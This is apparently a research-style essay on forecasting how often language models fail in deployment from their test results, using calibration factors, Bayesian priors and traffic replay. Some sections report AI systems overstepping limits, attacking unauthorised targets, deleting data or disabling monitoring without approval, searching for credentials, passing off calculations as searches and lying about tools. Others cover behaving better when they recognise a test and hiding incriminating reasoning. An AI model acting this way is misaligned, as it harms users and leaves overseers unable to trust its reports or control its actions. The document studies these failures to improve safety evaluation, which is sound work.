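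The natural way to set the scale of the prior is to estimate it from the other categories. Gelman illustrates this with an experiment designed like a farm trial, which had nine sources of variation, most with only four degrees of freedom. Separate flat priors couldn't rule out extremely large spreads. When he gave the nine spreads a common half-Cauchy prior and estimated its scale from the data, the central estimates mostly changed little, but the upper ends of the intervals fell sharply. The eight categories in OpenAI's data have only two degrees of freedom each, so a common prior could help even more there.

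### When history may not apply

A new model may differ from its predecessors in ways that past variation doesn't cover. Drug researchers face this when they reuse control groups from old trials to save patients in a new one. Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors in Clinical Trials with Historical Control Information*, start with the predicted range for the new trial's control group, calculated from the old trials, and use it as a prior that the new data then update. They illustrate the method with a trial that had only four earlier studies to draw on. To guard against a control group that turns out quite different, they add a second, much vaguer component. *hdbayes* (2025), which describes a software package for such analyses, writes the combination in a form that carries over to the calibration factor:

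prior for new log k = w × prediction from past releases + (1 − w) × vague distribution

The weight w is the developer's confidence that past releases are relevant at all. *Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) describes the two parts as competing models, one that uses historical data and one that does not.

This protection greatly reduces precision before release. Suppose past releases give a standard deviation of 0.75 for the new log k, so the 95% range is 4.3x either way. If the developer gives 20% weight to a vague distribution with the same centre and a standard deviation of 2.3 (about a factor of ten), the mixture's 95% range widens to 14x. A 20% weight isn't an extreme amount of doubt, since *bayprior* (2026), another software package, uses the same vague weight in its example.

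The vague part of the prior becomes useful in the first days of real use. If accurate early data show a rate twice the forecast, the weight on history rises from 80% to 89%, and past releases remain a useful guide. If the rate is ten times the forecast, that weight falls to 15%, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the new data. Without the vague part, the prior would keep estimates based on sparse early data too close to the original forecast.

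*Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019) warns that historical trials are usually few, so the assumed spread between them must be chosen carefully. The *bayprior* example uses three historical control groups and a half-normal prior of scale 1. The resulting prior allows the odds to differ from the central estimate by a factor of about 1.9 in either direction. The package also keeps the full distribution of the spread, so a regulator can see how much variation the analyst assumed. A company could keep the same record for an outside reviewer of its failure forecasts.

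### Software models with a random factor

Software engineers also moved from a fixed factor, such as Bell Labs' K, to a variable one. Teng and Pham (2006), in *A New Methodology for Predicting Software Reliability in the Random Field Environments*, treated the mismatch between testing and the field as a random variable η, a unitless environmental factor that represents everything unpredictable about the conditions in which customers run the program. They worked out two versions of the model, one with a gamma distribution for η and one with a beta distribution. Both fitted a telecommunications product's failure records well, in testing and in operation. A good fit to one product's history is weaker evidence than a correct forecast, but it shows that the model can describe both phases together.

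Treating the factor η as random changes the central forecast as well as the range. In a simple model of this type, η multiplies the rate at which a hidden fault causes a failure in the field. Suppose that a fault has a 13.5% chance of staying hidden through the first year at the average rate. If η is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, its average is still 1, but the chance of staying hidden rises to 21%. This happens because, compared with the average rate, the lower rate in quiet environments increases the chance of staying hidden by more than the higher rate in busy environments reduces it.

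The constant-factor forecast for a language model uses a geometric mean, so the true deployment rate is about as likely to be above it as below. But the rate tends to exceed the forecast by more than it falls short, so expected totals need a corresponding upward correction. If log k is normal with a standard deviation of 0.75, the average deployment rate is exp(0.75²/2), or about 1.3, times the forecast. A developer deciding how many reviewers it needs for harmful conversations should plan for this higher average.

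### Models that never reach users

All these intervals assume that past releases are a fair sample, but a developer releases only the models it judges safe enough, so deployment failure rates are rarely available for models with alarming test results.

Selecting models for release by their test rates does limited damage. If the company releases every model that fails less than 20% of a test, the released models have lower test rates, but their deployment rates at any given test rate are what they would have been anyway, so the factor stays right on average. However, the released models cover a narrower range of test rates, which makes it harder to learn how strongly deployment rates respond to test rates. Halving the range of log test rates doubles the standard error of a fitted slope. For half of the eight categories, the highest test rate among the first three GPT-5-series models was less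 than 1.7 times the lowest. And because the company doesn't release models with very high test rates, nobody has checked the formula on them, though that is where a forecast would matter most.

Companies also use expert testers, internal trials and early customers to decide which models to release, and they don't publish all of this evidence. This selection biases the factor estimated from past releases. Suppose the log factors of all finished models have a spread of 0.6, and the private evidence lets the company hold back the fifth of models with the highest factors. The average factor of the released models is then 19% too low for a newly finished model, which makes the forecast too optimistic. The forecast is also too confident, because the released models' log factors have a spread of only 0.46. Even with unlimited history, the 95% range would be 2.5x instead of 3.2x.

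The conversion factor from past releases is correct if the developer makes the forecast after the new model has passed the same private checks those releases passed, but it is too low if the model has only its test results so far. Outsiders usually can't tell which case applies.

A company may also shelve a finished model for a failure that its content tests don't cover, such as taking unauthorised actions. The model may have test rates in every category, even good ones, but it will have no deployment rate from general use, so it will be missing from a history of calibration factors.

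A developer can test how much a shelved model's missing factor matters by substituting a pessimistic guess. Suppose a company has the violence factors for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and guesses that a fourth, shelved model would have had a factor four times their average. Adding that value multiplies the central forecast by 1.4 and widens the range from 3.5x to 13x, even though a fourth release would normally narrow it. If such a guess would change a release decision, the interval from released models alone is not reliable enough to support that decision.

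### Choosing the best of several candidates

A company often trains several versions of a model and releases the one with the best test results. That version's low failure rate is then probably due in part to luck. Suppose five candidates each have a true failure rate of 10% and take a 400-item test. The lowest measured rate will typically be about 8.4%, so a forecast that multiplies it by a constant factor will be 16% too low. On a 140-item test, the lowest rate would be about 7.4% and the forecast would be 26% too low.

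If the company chose every past release in the same way as the new one, their test rates were too low by similar amounts. The factors calculated from those rates are therefore too high, which roughly cancels the error in the new release's test rate. The errors no longer cancel if the company starts choosing from more candidates, for example five instead of one, or starts using the test to choose between candidates after years of using it only as a final check.

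Larger tests reduce the role of luck, but a candidate may still be truly better at the test without being much better in use. If the exponent of 0.23 estimated from past releases also holds between candidates, a constant-factor forecast will be about 1.7x too low for a version that fails half as many test items as its rivals. A company that searches harder for low test failure rates will find more such versions.

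Drug companies have the same difficulty between phase 2, a mid-sized trial that shows whether a drug looks promising, and phase 3, the large trial that regulators rely on. *Optimal designs for phase II/III drug development programs* (Erdmann, Kirchner and colleagues, 2020) notes that companies usually base the decision to continue and the size of phase 3 on the phase 2 estimate. Since only promising drugs continue, that estimate tends to be too high, and a phase 3 trial planned around it will be too small. *Discounting phase 2 results when planning phase 3 clinical trials* (Kirby, Burke and colleagues, 2012) addresses this by reducing the phase 2 result before using it to plan phase 3.

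A similar discount works for test rates. It moves the winner's score back towards the average of all candidates:

discounted log e = (1 − λ) × winner's log e + λ × average log e

The weight λ is the share of the variance between candidates that comes from sampling error. Higgins and colleagues give the same formula for improving the estimate from a single study. If the candidates average 10%, the winner scores 7%, and half of the variance comes from sampling error, the discounted rate is √(7 × 10), or 8.4%. Retesting the winner on prompts that weren't used to choose it removes this bias without requiring an estimate of λ. Neither remedy corrects for a candidate that is better only on the test, so the developer should still apply an exponent below 1 to the discounted rate.

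## When the factor changes between generations

The calibration factor changes when the deployment rate and the test rate change by different proportions. If only the test rate falls, the factor rises and a forecast made with the old factor will be too low. If only the deployment rate falls, so does the factor, and the forecast will be too high. A developer that knows what has changed since the last release can therefore often guess the direction of the error, even if not its size.

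### Training against the test

Developers train the next model to avoid the failures a test reveals. Unless the training works equally well on failures that the test doesn't cover, the failure rate falls further on the test than in deployment, and the factor rises.

Software testers know this effect well. Wood (1996), in *Software Reliability Growth Models*, described it at Tandem Computers, which built machines for businesses that couldn't tolerate downtime. Tandem's testers kept adding tests, but Wood noted that "the code also learns the old tests", meaning that engineers had already fixed the defects those tests could find. A release could pass the old tests and still have as many undetected defects as the one before.

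A developer can measure part of the effect by keeping some prompts out of training. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) with prompts from several automated attackers. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. Suppose the failure rate on such a test falls from 20% to 4% on prompts from attackers used in training, and from 20% to 10% on prompts from the unfamiliar attacker. The drop to 10% is the better basis for a forecast, though it may still be too optimistic, because unfamiliar attacks also differ from ordinary use.

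The GPT-5-series data only loosely fit a rising factor. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, the factor rose in five of the seven categories where both models have a factor, and the typical change across all seven was an increase of about 1.5x. But the factor for violent wrongdoing fell by 3.6x, and some of the increases may come from the change of scoring method in March. Training against a tested failure can also work just as well outside the test, as it did for sycophancy in GPT-5.

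### Prompts that older models failed

The factor can also rise when nobody has trained on the test, because prompts taken from one model's failures are harder for that model than for its successors. Suppose a test consists entirely of prompts that the older model reliably fails. A newer model fails just as often in real use, but fails only 40% of the test prompts. The newer model's factor is then 2.5 times as high, so a forecast based on the older model's factor would be 2.5 times too low.

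OpenAI describes this kind of selection in several of Astra's tests. The attackers who wrote the jailbreak prompts were told to defeat past GPT models, and OpenAI says it therefore expected lower scores for GPT-5.5 and for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. The factuality test uses conversations in which users of earlier models had reported errors. Astra did better than Sol on both tests, but some of the gain would probably have appeared even if the two models were equally good.

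This cause produces a jump more often than a steady trend. The factor rises between the last model that supplied prompts and the first that didn't, then stays the same until the developer refreshes the test. Adding the newest model's failures to the test raises that model's test rate and so lowers its factor. A developer that records which model supplied each prompt can reduce the problem by scoring every model only on prompts from other models.

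### Models that recognise tests

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test failure rate falls but its deployment failure rate does not. A constant effect does not distort the deployment estimate, because past factors already include it. The factor rises if newer models recognise more tests or respond more strongly when they do. Suppose a model would fail 10% of test items if it recognised none of them, but it recognises 30% and behaves perfectly on those. Its measured failure rate is 7%. If its successor has the same underlying tendencies but recognises 60% of the items, its measured rate is 4%, so the factor is 1.75 times as high.

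Models can already identify most conventional tests when asked. In the sorting exercise described earlier, Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 labelled almost every test transcript correctly and mistook about one in 20 real conversations for a test. The tests included measures of scheming and cheating on tasks, two coding benchmarks and two sets of questions with known answers. The model's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". In many of the real conversations it mislabelled, users were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

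Recognising a test when asked is different from considering the possibility unprompted. In the alignment tests, GPT-5.2's reasoning included a statement that it was in such a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% in real use. Models can hardly get better at recognising tests when asked, so further drift would have to come from models considering the possibility more often, or acting on it more.

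Some evidence suggests that newer models more often consider whether they are being tested. On a shared set of simulated coding tasks, OpenAI found signs of test awareness in 9.6% of Astra's reasoning and 2.8% of Sol's. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found it in 41.1% of Astra's samples and 27.7% of GPT-5.5's at the same reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. When OpenAI left out every task where either model had shown awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so stated awareness doesn't explain that improvement.

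The check can't rule out awareness that a model never writes down. OpenAI also found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it, so a future fall in stated awareness would not show that awareness itself had fallen. The whole problem is probably smaller for Challenging Prompts, because they come from real conversations and lack most of the cues.

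### New tools and new users

A new tool gives a model new ways to fail that the old test doesn't cover, so the deployment rate rises, the test rate stays the same, and the factor goes up. New users can move the factor in either direction. It would rise if a product attracted people who want forbidden content, and fall if a company rolled the same model out to accountants.

Williams and colleagues measured how much a change in conversations matters by having GPT-5.4 write replies in conversations from both GPT-5.2's deployment and its own. The model and the software around it were the same both times, so the difference comes from the conversations, including the earlier replies already in them. If that had been the only source of error in their forecasts, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5x. That is modest drift for the worst of 20 categories, but it covers only one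 step between similar chat products. The team warns against treating its results as evidence about sudden changes in what a model can do, such as new tools.

Conversations and products also change while a single model is in use. In the team's weekly data, the median variation within a deployment was larger than the median variation between adjacent deployments. Above the 75th percentile, the variation between deployments was larger, so the largest changes tended to come with new models.

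Neither half of this finding isolates the effect of users, because OpenAI also changed system prompts during the deployments. Weekly samples are also smaller than whole-deployment samples, so chance probably adds to the variation within each deployment. Even so, a deployment rate from a model's launch month may be a poor guide to conditions when its successor launches. A developer can reduce this drift by measuring every release over the same period after launch and again in the last few weeks before the next launch.

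### Changed safeguards

Stronger safeguards lower the factor if the developer counts failures after filtering. The size of the change can be hard to work out from what companies publish. OpenAI says that the cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models. If the old filter stopped 5% of harmful replies and the new one stops 50%, the share that reaches users falls from 95% to 50%, and the factor roughly halves. If the old filter stopped 9% and the new one stops 90%, the factor falls to about a ninth of its old value. Some of the extra blocked activity may also be harmless.

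The same safeguard can have different effects on different models. OpenAI tested Sol and Astra on office and browser tasks in which a model could accidentally cause harm, such as by sending money or data without permission. It ran the test once on the bare models and once with a policy, on by default for users, that specifies when the model should ask for confirmation. The policy reduced Sol's rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%.

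A developer that knew both of Sol's rates but only Astra's bare-model rate would have forecast 8.0 × 3.4 / 18.8, or about 1.4%, for Astra with the policy. The observed rate was 3.0%, about twice the forecast. Astra had apparently already learned much of the caution that the policy adds, so the policy had less effect. As developers train models to handle risks that filters and instructions used to handle, the factor for converting bare-model failure rates into protected ones should rise, even when the safeguards stay the same.

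### How much better is Astra than Sol?

These causes can act together, leaving a developer with several tests that all show improvement but by very different amounts. This happened with Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI built one of its new tests after its agents attacked the AI-hosting company Hugging Face in July while working on difficult hacking exercises. The test uses the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of such exercises, and adds a second target that the model has no permission to attack. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. The system card gives 55.4% for Sol at maximum reasoning effort.

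OpenAI also simulated how its own staff would use the models. It took 54,218 past tasks from its coding product Codex, had each model continue them, and ran an automated monitor over the results. The monitor raised serious flags on 0.135% of the tasks for Sol and 0.063% for Astra, for actions such as deleting data without approval or disabling monitoring. The table lists these results with others from the system card.

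| Measure | Sol | Astra | Sol ÷ Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the forbidden ExploitGym target | 48% | 0% | no ratio |
| False data labels in a simulated research task (Apollo) | 36% | 0.17% | 212 |
| Harmful outcomes in office tasks, bare model | 18.8% | 3.4% | 5.5 |
| Working around access warnings | 64% | 19% | 3.4 |
| Serious flags in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% | 2.1 |
| Minor flags in simulated coding work | 19.5% | 13.6% | 1.4 |

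Suppose a developer knew that Sol overreached in 100 of every 100,000 real tasks and scaled this figure by the relative change on a test to forecast Astra's rate. Depending on the test, the forecast would be 0, 0.5, 18, 30 or 47 per 100,000 tasks. The tests measure different behaviours, so their results needn't agree, but a developer rarely has a test that exactly matches the deployed failure and so has to choose one of them.

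The simulated coding result is the closest to real use, and it shows one of the smallest improvements. It is imprecise because it comes from 73 flagged tasks for Sol and 34 for Astra. By the usual formula for two counts, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Astra was also flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, even though it was flagged less often overall.

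A simulation by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave less favourable results. It set difficult security exercises in which internet access seemed to be available by accident, and other models simulated the outside world. Astra sometimes attacked simulated targets outside the exercise, and the institute later reported more of this behaviour from Astra than from Sol. OpenAI reports that Astra attacked such targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. This thirtyfold drop from rewording the instructions is larger than most of the differences between the two models in the table.

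OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) presents Astra as better aligned than Sol. OpenAI says that it built several of the tests after Astra's training had finished, and that it never built training exercises to target the ExploitGym test. It did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks, and it regards Astra's ExploitGym result as some evidence that this training generalised. Critics answer that Astra improved most on tests resembling the Hugging Face incident and much less in realistic work, as one would expect if OpenAI had fixed particular failures without changing the underlying tendency. They also argue that Astra could easily have recognised the ExploitGym problems as a test.

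UK AISI's simulation may instead overstate the danger, if Astra attacked only because it believed nothing was real. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, but the institute says it is unclear how much this influenced Astra's actions.

The disagreement matters less for forecasting than for judging the model's character. OpenAI says that finding no attacks on the ExploitGym target doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use, and it recommends reading the result alongside the simulated coding work, which still shows failures. On either account, the large drop on the targeted test is a poor estimate of the drop in real use, and applying Sol's factor for that test to Astra would forecast no failures in deployment.

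### Tandem's changing method

Tandem's experience shows how hard it is to keep one method working across releases. Wood fitted a reliability growth model of the kind described earlier to test data from four software releases and used it to predict how many defects remained in each. Wood then compared the predictions with the number of defects found in the first year of use. The counts are scaled to protect confidential data.

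| Release | Defects found | Defects predicted | Predicted ÷ found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 33 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 8 | 64 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 20 | 23 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 9 | 10 | 1.11 |
| 2 and 3 combined | 28 | 33 | 1.18 |

Three of the four predictions were excellent, but the one for release 2 was eight times too high. Release 2 was a preliminary version that very few customers used, so most of its remaining defects had little chance to cause trouble. Wood then treated releases 2 and 3 as a single product to which engineers had added code halfway through testing. This required a two-stage model, which shifts the dates of the early defects to what they would have been if all the code had been present from the start. The prediction for the combined product was close.

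For Release 4, Wood instead added the testing hours of groups working on other products to the total, because those groups had reported many of the release's defects. He concluded that no single method seemed able to capture all the differences between releases.

Wood anticipated the objection that a method altered for each release will always look good, and replied that the differences were evident during testing, before the field results. This defence is stronger for release 4 than for release 2, because he writes that he examined release 2 in detail after its prediction had turned out far too high. A developer that adjusts its calibration factor for a new model's circumstances should record the adjustment and the reason for it before release, so that others can check when it was made.

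Williams and colleagues count failures per turn, which avoids the simplest version of the release 2 problem, since a model with few users will have fewer failures but not a lower rate. Counting per turn doesn't help if the few early users are unusual. A model that a company first offers to selected organisations may have a very different failure rate there than it later has among the general public.

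### Giving recent releases more weight

If the factor drifts, old releases are less relevant than new ones. In the hate category, for example, GPT-5.4 had an observed rate of 39 failures per 100,000 turns. Using the average of the three earlier factors gave a forecast of 15, and using the latest factor gave 48. The factor had grown by an average of 2.9x per release, and assuming that this trend would continue gives a forecast of about 140.

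The latest factor was most accurate for hate, but only with a test score that OpenAI later revised. Across the seven categories compared earlier, it was no more accurate than the average. Extrapolating the trend was much less accurate, with a typical error of 2.3x.

The trend fails because most of the factors did not keep moving in the same direction. Of the eight categories with factors for the first three releases, only harassment and hate moved in the same direction twice. The other six fell from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 and rose from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. Such reversals typically come from temporary disturbances, such as an unlucky test sample, that disappear at the next release. However, the categories tend to move together, so these six reversals may have a single cause.

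A random-walk model allows for both temporary disturbances and lasting drift. It assumes

true log k = previous release's true log k + step

measured log k = true log k + error

Each step has variance τ² and carries over to later generations, because each new value starts from the one before. Each error has variance σ² and affects only one measurement. If τ is zero, the true factor never changes and the best estimate is the average of all past measured factors. If σ is zero, the best estimate is the latest measured factor, because it already includes every earlier step.

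Between these extremes, the developer updates its estimate after each release:

new estimate = old estimate + G × (latest measured log k − old estimate)

G = (V + τ²) / (V + τ² + σ²)

V is the variance of the old estimate. The gain, G, is the share of each surprise that the developer treats as lasting. After each update, V becomes G × σ².

When τ² and σ² are equal, the estimate after the first release is that release's log k, and V is σ². G is 2/3 at the second release and 5/8 at the third. The third release therefore has a weight of 5/8, the second 1/4 and the first 1/8. The resulting forecast for hate is 27 per 100,000, which is about 1.5x too low.

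The model also shows how quickly old information loses value. Suppose the steps have a standard deviation of 0.4 and the developer knows the current factor exactly. The 95% range for the next release is then 2.2x either way. If the developer skips measuring deployment rates for three releases and forecasts the fourth, the range widens to 4.8x either way.

Medical statisticians use a simpler device, the power prior, to give old trials less weight than new ones. It raises the likelihood of the old data, meaning the probability of those data under each possible value of the factor, to a power a between 0 and 1:

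prior for new log k ∝ (likelihood of old data)^a × initial prior

The developer counts the old data fully when the power a is 1 and ignores them when it is 0. For normally distributed errors, the power multiplies the old data's information by a, so a release with a at 0.5 counts as half a release. A developer can give each release its own power. If the power halves with each generation back, the last three releases count as 1, 1/2 and 1/4, or 1.75 releases in total. Their weights in the average are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and the forecast for hate is 25 per 100,000.

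The next table compares all these methods on GPT-5.4, with the no-change forecast for reference.

| Method | Hate forecast (39 observed) | Typical error, seven categories |
|---|---|---|
| Average factor | 15 | 1.67x |
| Latest factor | 48 | 1.66x |
| Extrapolated trend | 140 | 2.28x |
| Random walk, equal variances | 27 | 1.46x |
| Power prior, weight halving | 25 | 1.47x |
| No change | 18 | 1.45x |

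The two weighted methods beat both the average and the latest factor, but overall they did no better than assuming no change. In three of the seven categories, the average factor's forecast was too low and the latest factor's was too high. The weighted forecasts were closer than either for two of these, sexual content and sexual content involving minors, but the latest factor was closest for hate. When the same random-walk weighting is used to forecast GPT-5.2 from the two models before it, the typical error is 2.0x, about the same as with a plain average and much worse than the 1.4x from assuming no change. All the factor-based methods also assume that the deployment rate moves in full proportion to the test rate, which the earlier comparisons gave good reason to doubt.

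The weights in both methods are illustrative choices. In principle, a developer can estimate τ and σ from its own release history, because lasting steps make distant releases differ more than adjacent ones, while temporary errors do not. Three or four releases are too few to do this for a single category. Pooling categories helps, as it does when estimating the spread, but movements shared across categories limit the benefit.

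The random walk suits gradual change, such as a slow shift in who uses a product. The power prior is easier to explain and lets a developer discount a particular release for a stated reason, such as giving GPT-5.2 half weight because its data include the holidays. Neither handles a sudden break well. The vague component described earlier handles one better, because it keeps the forecast close to history and drops history only when it clearly doesn't fit.

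### Failures with no past factor

Some failures are new to a release, so earlier releases provide no calibration factor for forecasting them. For example, calculator hacking, OpenAI's term for passing off browser calculations as searches, first appeared in GPT-5.1.

Once a developer has measured a failure's deployment rate, they can forecast that the next model will have the same rate, but this forecast may be poor. Williams and colleagues measured calculator hacking at 11.0 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.2 and 35.2 for GPT-5.4, a 3.2x increase. Lying about tools also rose by 3.2x, and encouraging emotional reliance by 2.5x. Across the 11 categories in their data with no matching Challenging Prompts rate, the no-change forecast has a typical error of about 1.95x, compared with 1.45x in the seven categories above. Developers therefore most need a better forecast than the last rate for the failures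 where they lack a factor.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. The company later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not included a specific test for sycophancy. Deployment records from earlier versions would not have helped much either, because a forecast that assumes no change between versions misses this kind of jump.

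A developer that has written a test for a new failure can use the factors from other categories until it has one for that failure. For GPT-5.4, the seven available factors have a geometric mean of about 0.004. Treating the new category as another draw from the same group gives a 95% range from about 11 times lower to 11 times higher. If a model failed 10% of the new test, the forecast would be 40 failures per 100,000 turns, with a range from about 3.5 to 450. The forecast might distinguish a rare problem from a very common one, but little more. It also assumes that the developer chose the new prompts in the same way as Challenging Prompts, and that failures such as misusing a tool behave like disallowed content.

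It is usually better to fill in the missing history by running the new test on the previous model and regrading that model's saved conversations, as with rescored tests. This gives a matched pair of test and deployment failure rates within days, without waiting for another release. It doesn't work for failures that require a new tool, because the previous model didn't have that tool.

### When to set history aside

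Some signs that the factor may have changed are visible before release. The clearest is a change to the test or grader when the developer can no longer rescore the old models, because the past factors were then calculated from a different measurement. Another is a test failure rate far outside the range of earlier models, especially a sudden drop to zero. The developer should also write some new prompts after training has finished and run both the old and new models on them. If the new model's failure rate is half the old model's on the established test but nearly the same on the new prompts, the old factor will probably give too low a forecast.

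We should be equally suspicious when tests of the same behaviour disagree, especially if one shows improvement and another shows the reverse. The same applies when a model becomes much more aware of being tested, or when its reasoning is no longer legible, which would make such a change hard to see.

In all these cases the test is in doubt, but the previous model's deployment rate is still useful. The developer can set the exponent on the test result to zero, which gives the no-change forecast. If the product has changed, with new tools, a new group of users or very different safeguards, the old deployment rate is also in doubt. A small staged release is then more informative than any past ratio.

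Early results can also show that a factor the developer relied on has failed. For violence, the pooled range for GPT-5.4 ran from 3.3 to 77 failures per 100,000 turns, with a central forecast of 16. If the first 100,000 turns had produced 100 failures, sampling chance could not plausibly have explained the gap from that forecast. OpenAI would then have had good reason to drop the old factor and estimate the rate from the new conversations alone.

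## Replaying recent traffic and correcting the result

Calibration factors vary so much partly because Challenging Prompts is so unlike ordinary use. A developer can avoid this problem by drawing test items from real use, so that the test failure rate is already close to the deployment failure rate. OpenAI calls its version of this method deployment simulation.

### How deployment simulation works

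Suppose GPT-5.2 is in use and the developer wants to forecast GPT-5.4's failure rates. The developer picks user messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations, after removing details that identify the users, and deletes everything that follows each message. GPT-5.4 then writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those in the product. Graders label the new replies, and the share that fail in a category is the forecast for that category. After release, the developer runs the same graders on GPT-5.4's real conversations to check the forecasts.

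The replayed replies can also contain failures that nobody has defined yet, so Williams and colleagues run an automated audit on them before finalising the list of categories. They found that this audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited to one fairly common behaviour that they already knew about.

The earlier picture of real use, with a share h of hard prompts, explains why the calibration factor should now be close to 1. Replayed conversations contain hard and ordinary prompts in the same proportions as real use, so the test failure rate is

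e = h × p + (1 − h) × q

This is also the formula for the deployment rate d, so k = d / e = 1. Training that fixes only the hard prompts no longer makes the forecast wrong, because the test includes ordinary prompts too. Recognising tests also improves the model's behaviour in the replay little, if at all, since GPT-5.2 took replayed conversations for tests about as rarely as it did real ones. k should differ from 1 only if the new model's users have different conversations from those replayed, or if the replay runs the model differently from the product.

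For GPT-5.4, the observed rate divided by the replay forecast ranged from 0.67 to 3.5 across the nine categories of disallowed content. The factors for Challenging Prompts ranged from 0.0008 to 0.016.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared forecast and observed rates for 20 categories in each of three releases. They made the GPT-5.4 forecasts without seeing the outcomes, and those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. Across the 60 pairs, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate, and OpenAI puts the median error at 1.5x.

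Some failures are always far more common than others, which makes a high correlation easy to get. Across GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the replay forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the observed rates, and GPT-5.2's old rates do almost as well, at 0.87. The size of the errors is more informative. Fifteen of the 20 forecasts were within 2x of the observed rate, and 19 were within 5x. However, all nine errors above 1.5x were underestimates, so the forecasts made GPT-5.4 look safer than it was.

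The worst error was for calculator hacking, where the replay forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The replay had predicted a large fall in this behaviour, but it became three times as common. The other categories with errors above 2x were extremism (3.5x too low), emotional reliance (3.0x), fabricated facts (2.5x) and claims of real-world experiences (2.2x).

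### Where the errors came from

Williams and colleagues split each error in two with the replays described earlier, in which GPT-5.4 wrote replies in GPT-5.2's conversations and in its own. The gap between the two replays came from the change in conversations. Any gap between the replay of GPT-5.4's own conversations and the observed rate came from the simulated environment. The two parts multiply to give the full error:

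observed / forecast = (observed / own replay) × (own replay / forecast)

The paper's table of disallowed content allows the same calculation for earlier models, assuming the extra simulated rate listed for each model comes from replaying that model's own conversations. For GPT-5.2, the harassment forecast was 29.2 per 100,000, the replay of its own conversations gave 37.6, and the observed rate was 56.0. The environment therefore made the forecast 1.49x too low and the change in conversations made it 1.29x too low, for a total of 1.92x. For GPT-5.1, the environment made the forecast 2.06x too low, but the change in conversations raised it by a factor of 1.13, so the forecast was 1.82x too low overall.

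For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5x instead of 21x. The team suspects the main problem was that it sampled replies through different software from what serves ChatGPT, and it has since fixed this. Calculator hacking involves a browser tool, so a replay that handles tools even slightly differently from the product could easily miss it.

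The change in conversations sometimes causes more error than the environment does. For GPT-5.2, it accounts for a typical error of 2.0x across the nine categories of disallowed content, while the environment accounts for only 1.2x. The largest gap that chance can't explain is in violent wrongdoing, where GPT-5.2 failed at a rate of 6.2 per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.1's conversations and 26.2 in its own, close to the observed 24.9. Judging by the smoothed rates, the first two figures represent about 11 and 48 failures, each in roughly 185,000 replies.

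One possible reason is that the replayed conversations include the old model's earlier replies. If GPT-5.2 was more willing than GPT-5.1 to go along with the early stages of a violent request, its own conversations would more often reach a point where the next reply fails. A replay of GPT-5.1's conversations would contain few such points. Better software for sampling replies would not fix this error.

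Using the newest conversations might reduce it. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from long periods to cover seasonal changes, but later concluded that the most recent traffic might have been better. For its own coding agents, OpenAI also includes conversations that staff have already had with a nearly finished version of the new model.

### Simulating tools

A coding agent is harder to replay than a chatbot because it may call hundreds of tools in one task. The tools' responses depend on files, websites and servers that have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would risk the damage that the test is meant to predict.

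The team's solution is to have another language model play the part of the tools. It tested this on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI employees' use of Codex. A judge based on GPT-5.4 saw a real and a simulated ending to the same task and had to pick the real one. At first, it chose the simulated ending only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the simulator four aids:

- the original conversation, so that identical tool calls could get identical responses
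- a copy of the code as it was at the time, on which it could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and responses
- read-only access to network services.

With all four, the judge chose the simulated ending 49.5% of the time, close to chance. In tests for the GPT-5.6 card, GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge and chose the simulated version 42% of the time. The simulation may have been less realistic, or the newer judge may have been better at spotting it.

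There is some evidence that OpenAI's replay gave an accurate forecast, though realistic tool responses don't guarantee one. The replay indicated that Sol would take seriously objectionable actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports that it then saw increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's real use of Sol.

### Correcting the forecast

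The remaining error can itself be calibrated on past releases. The correction factor c is the observed rate divided by the replay forecast, and

d_new = c × replay rate of the new model

The calibration formula also applies when the test is a replay of recent traffic. Harassment is the strongest example in its favor. The replay forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were 38.6, 29.2 and 36.5 per 100,000, and the observed rates were 70.4, 56.0 and 63.4. The observed rates were therefore 1.82, 1.92 and 1.74 times the forecasts. Multiplying the GPT-5.4 forecast by the geometric mean of the first two ratios, 1.87, raises it to 68.3, which changes the error from 42% too low to 8% too high.

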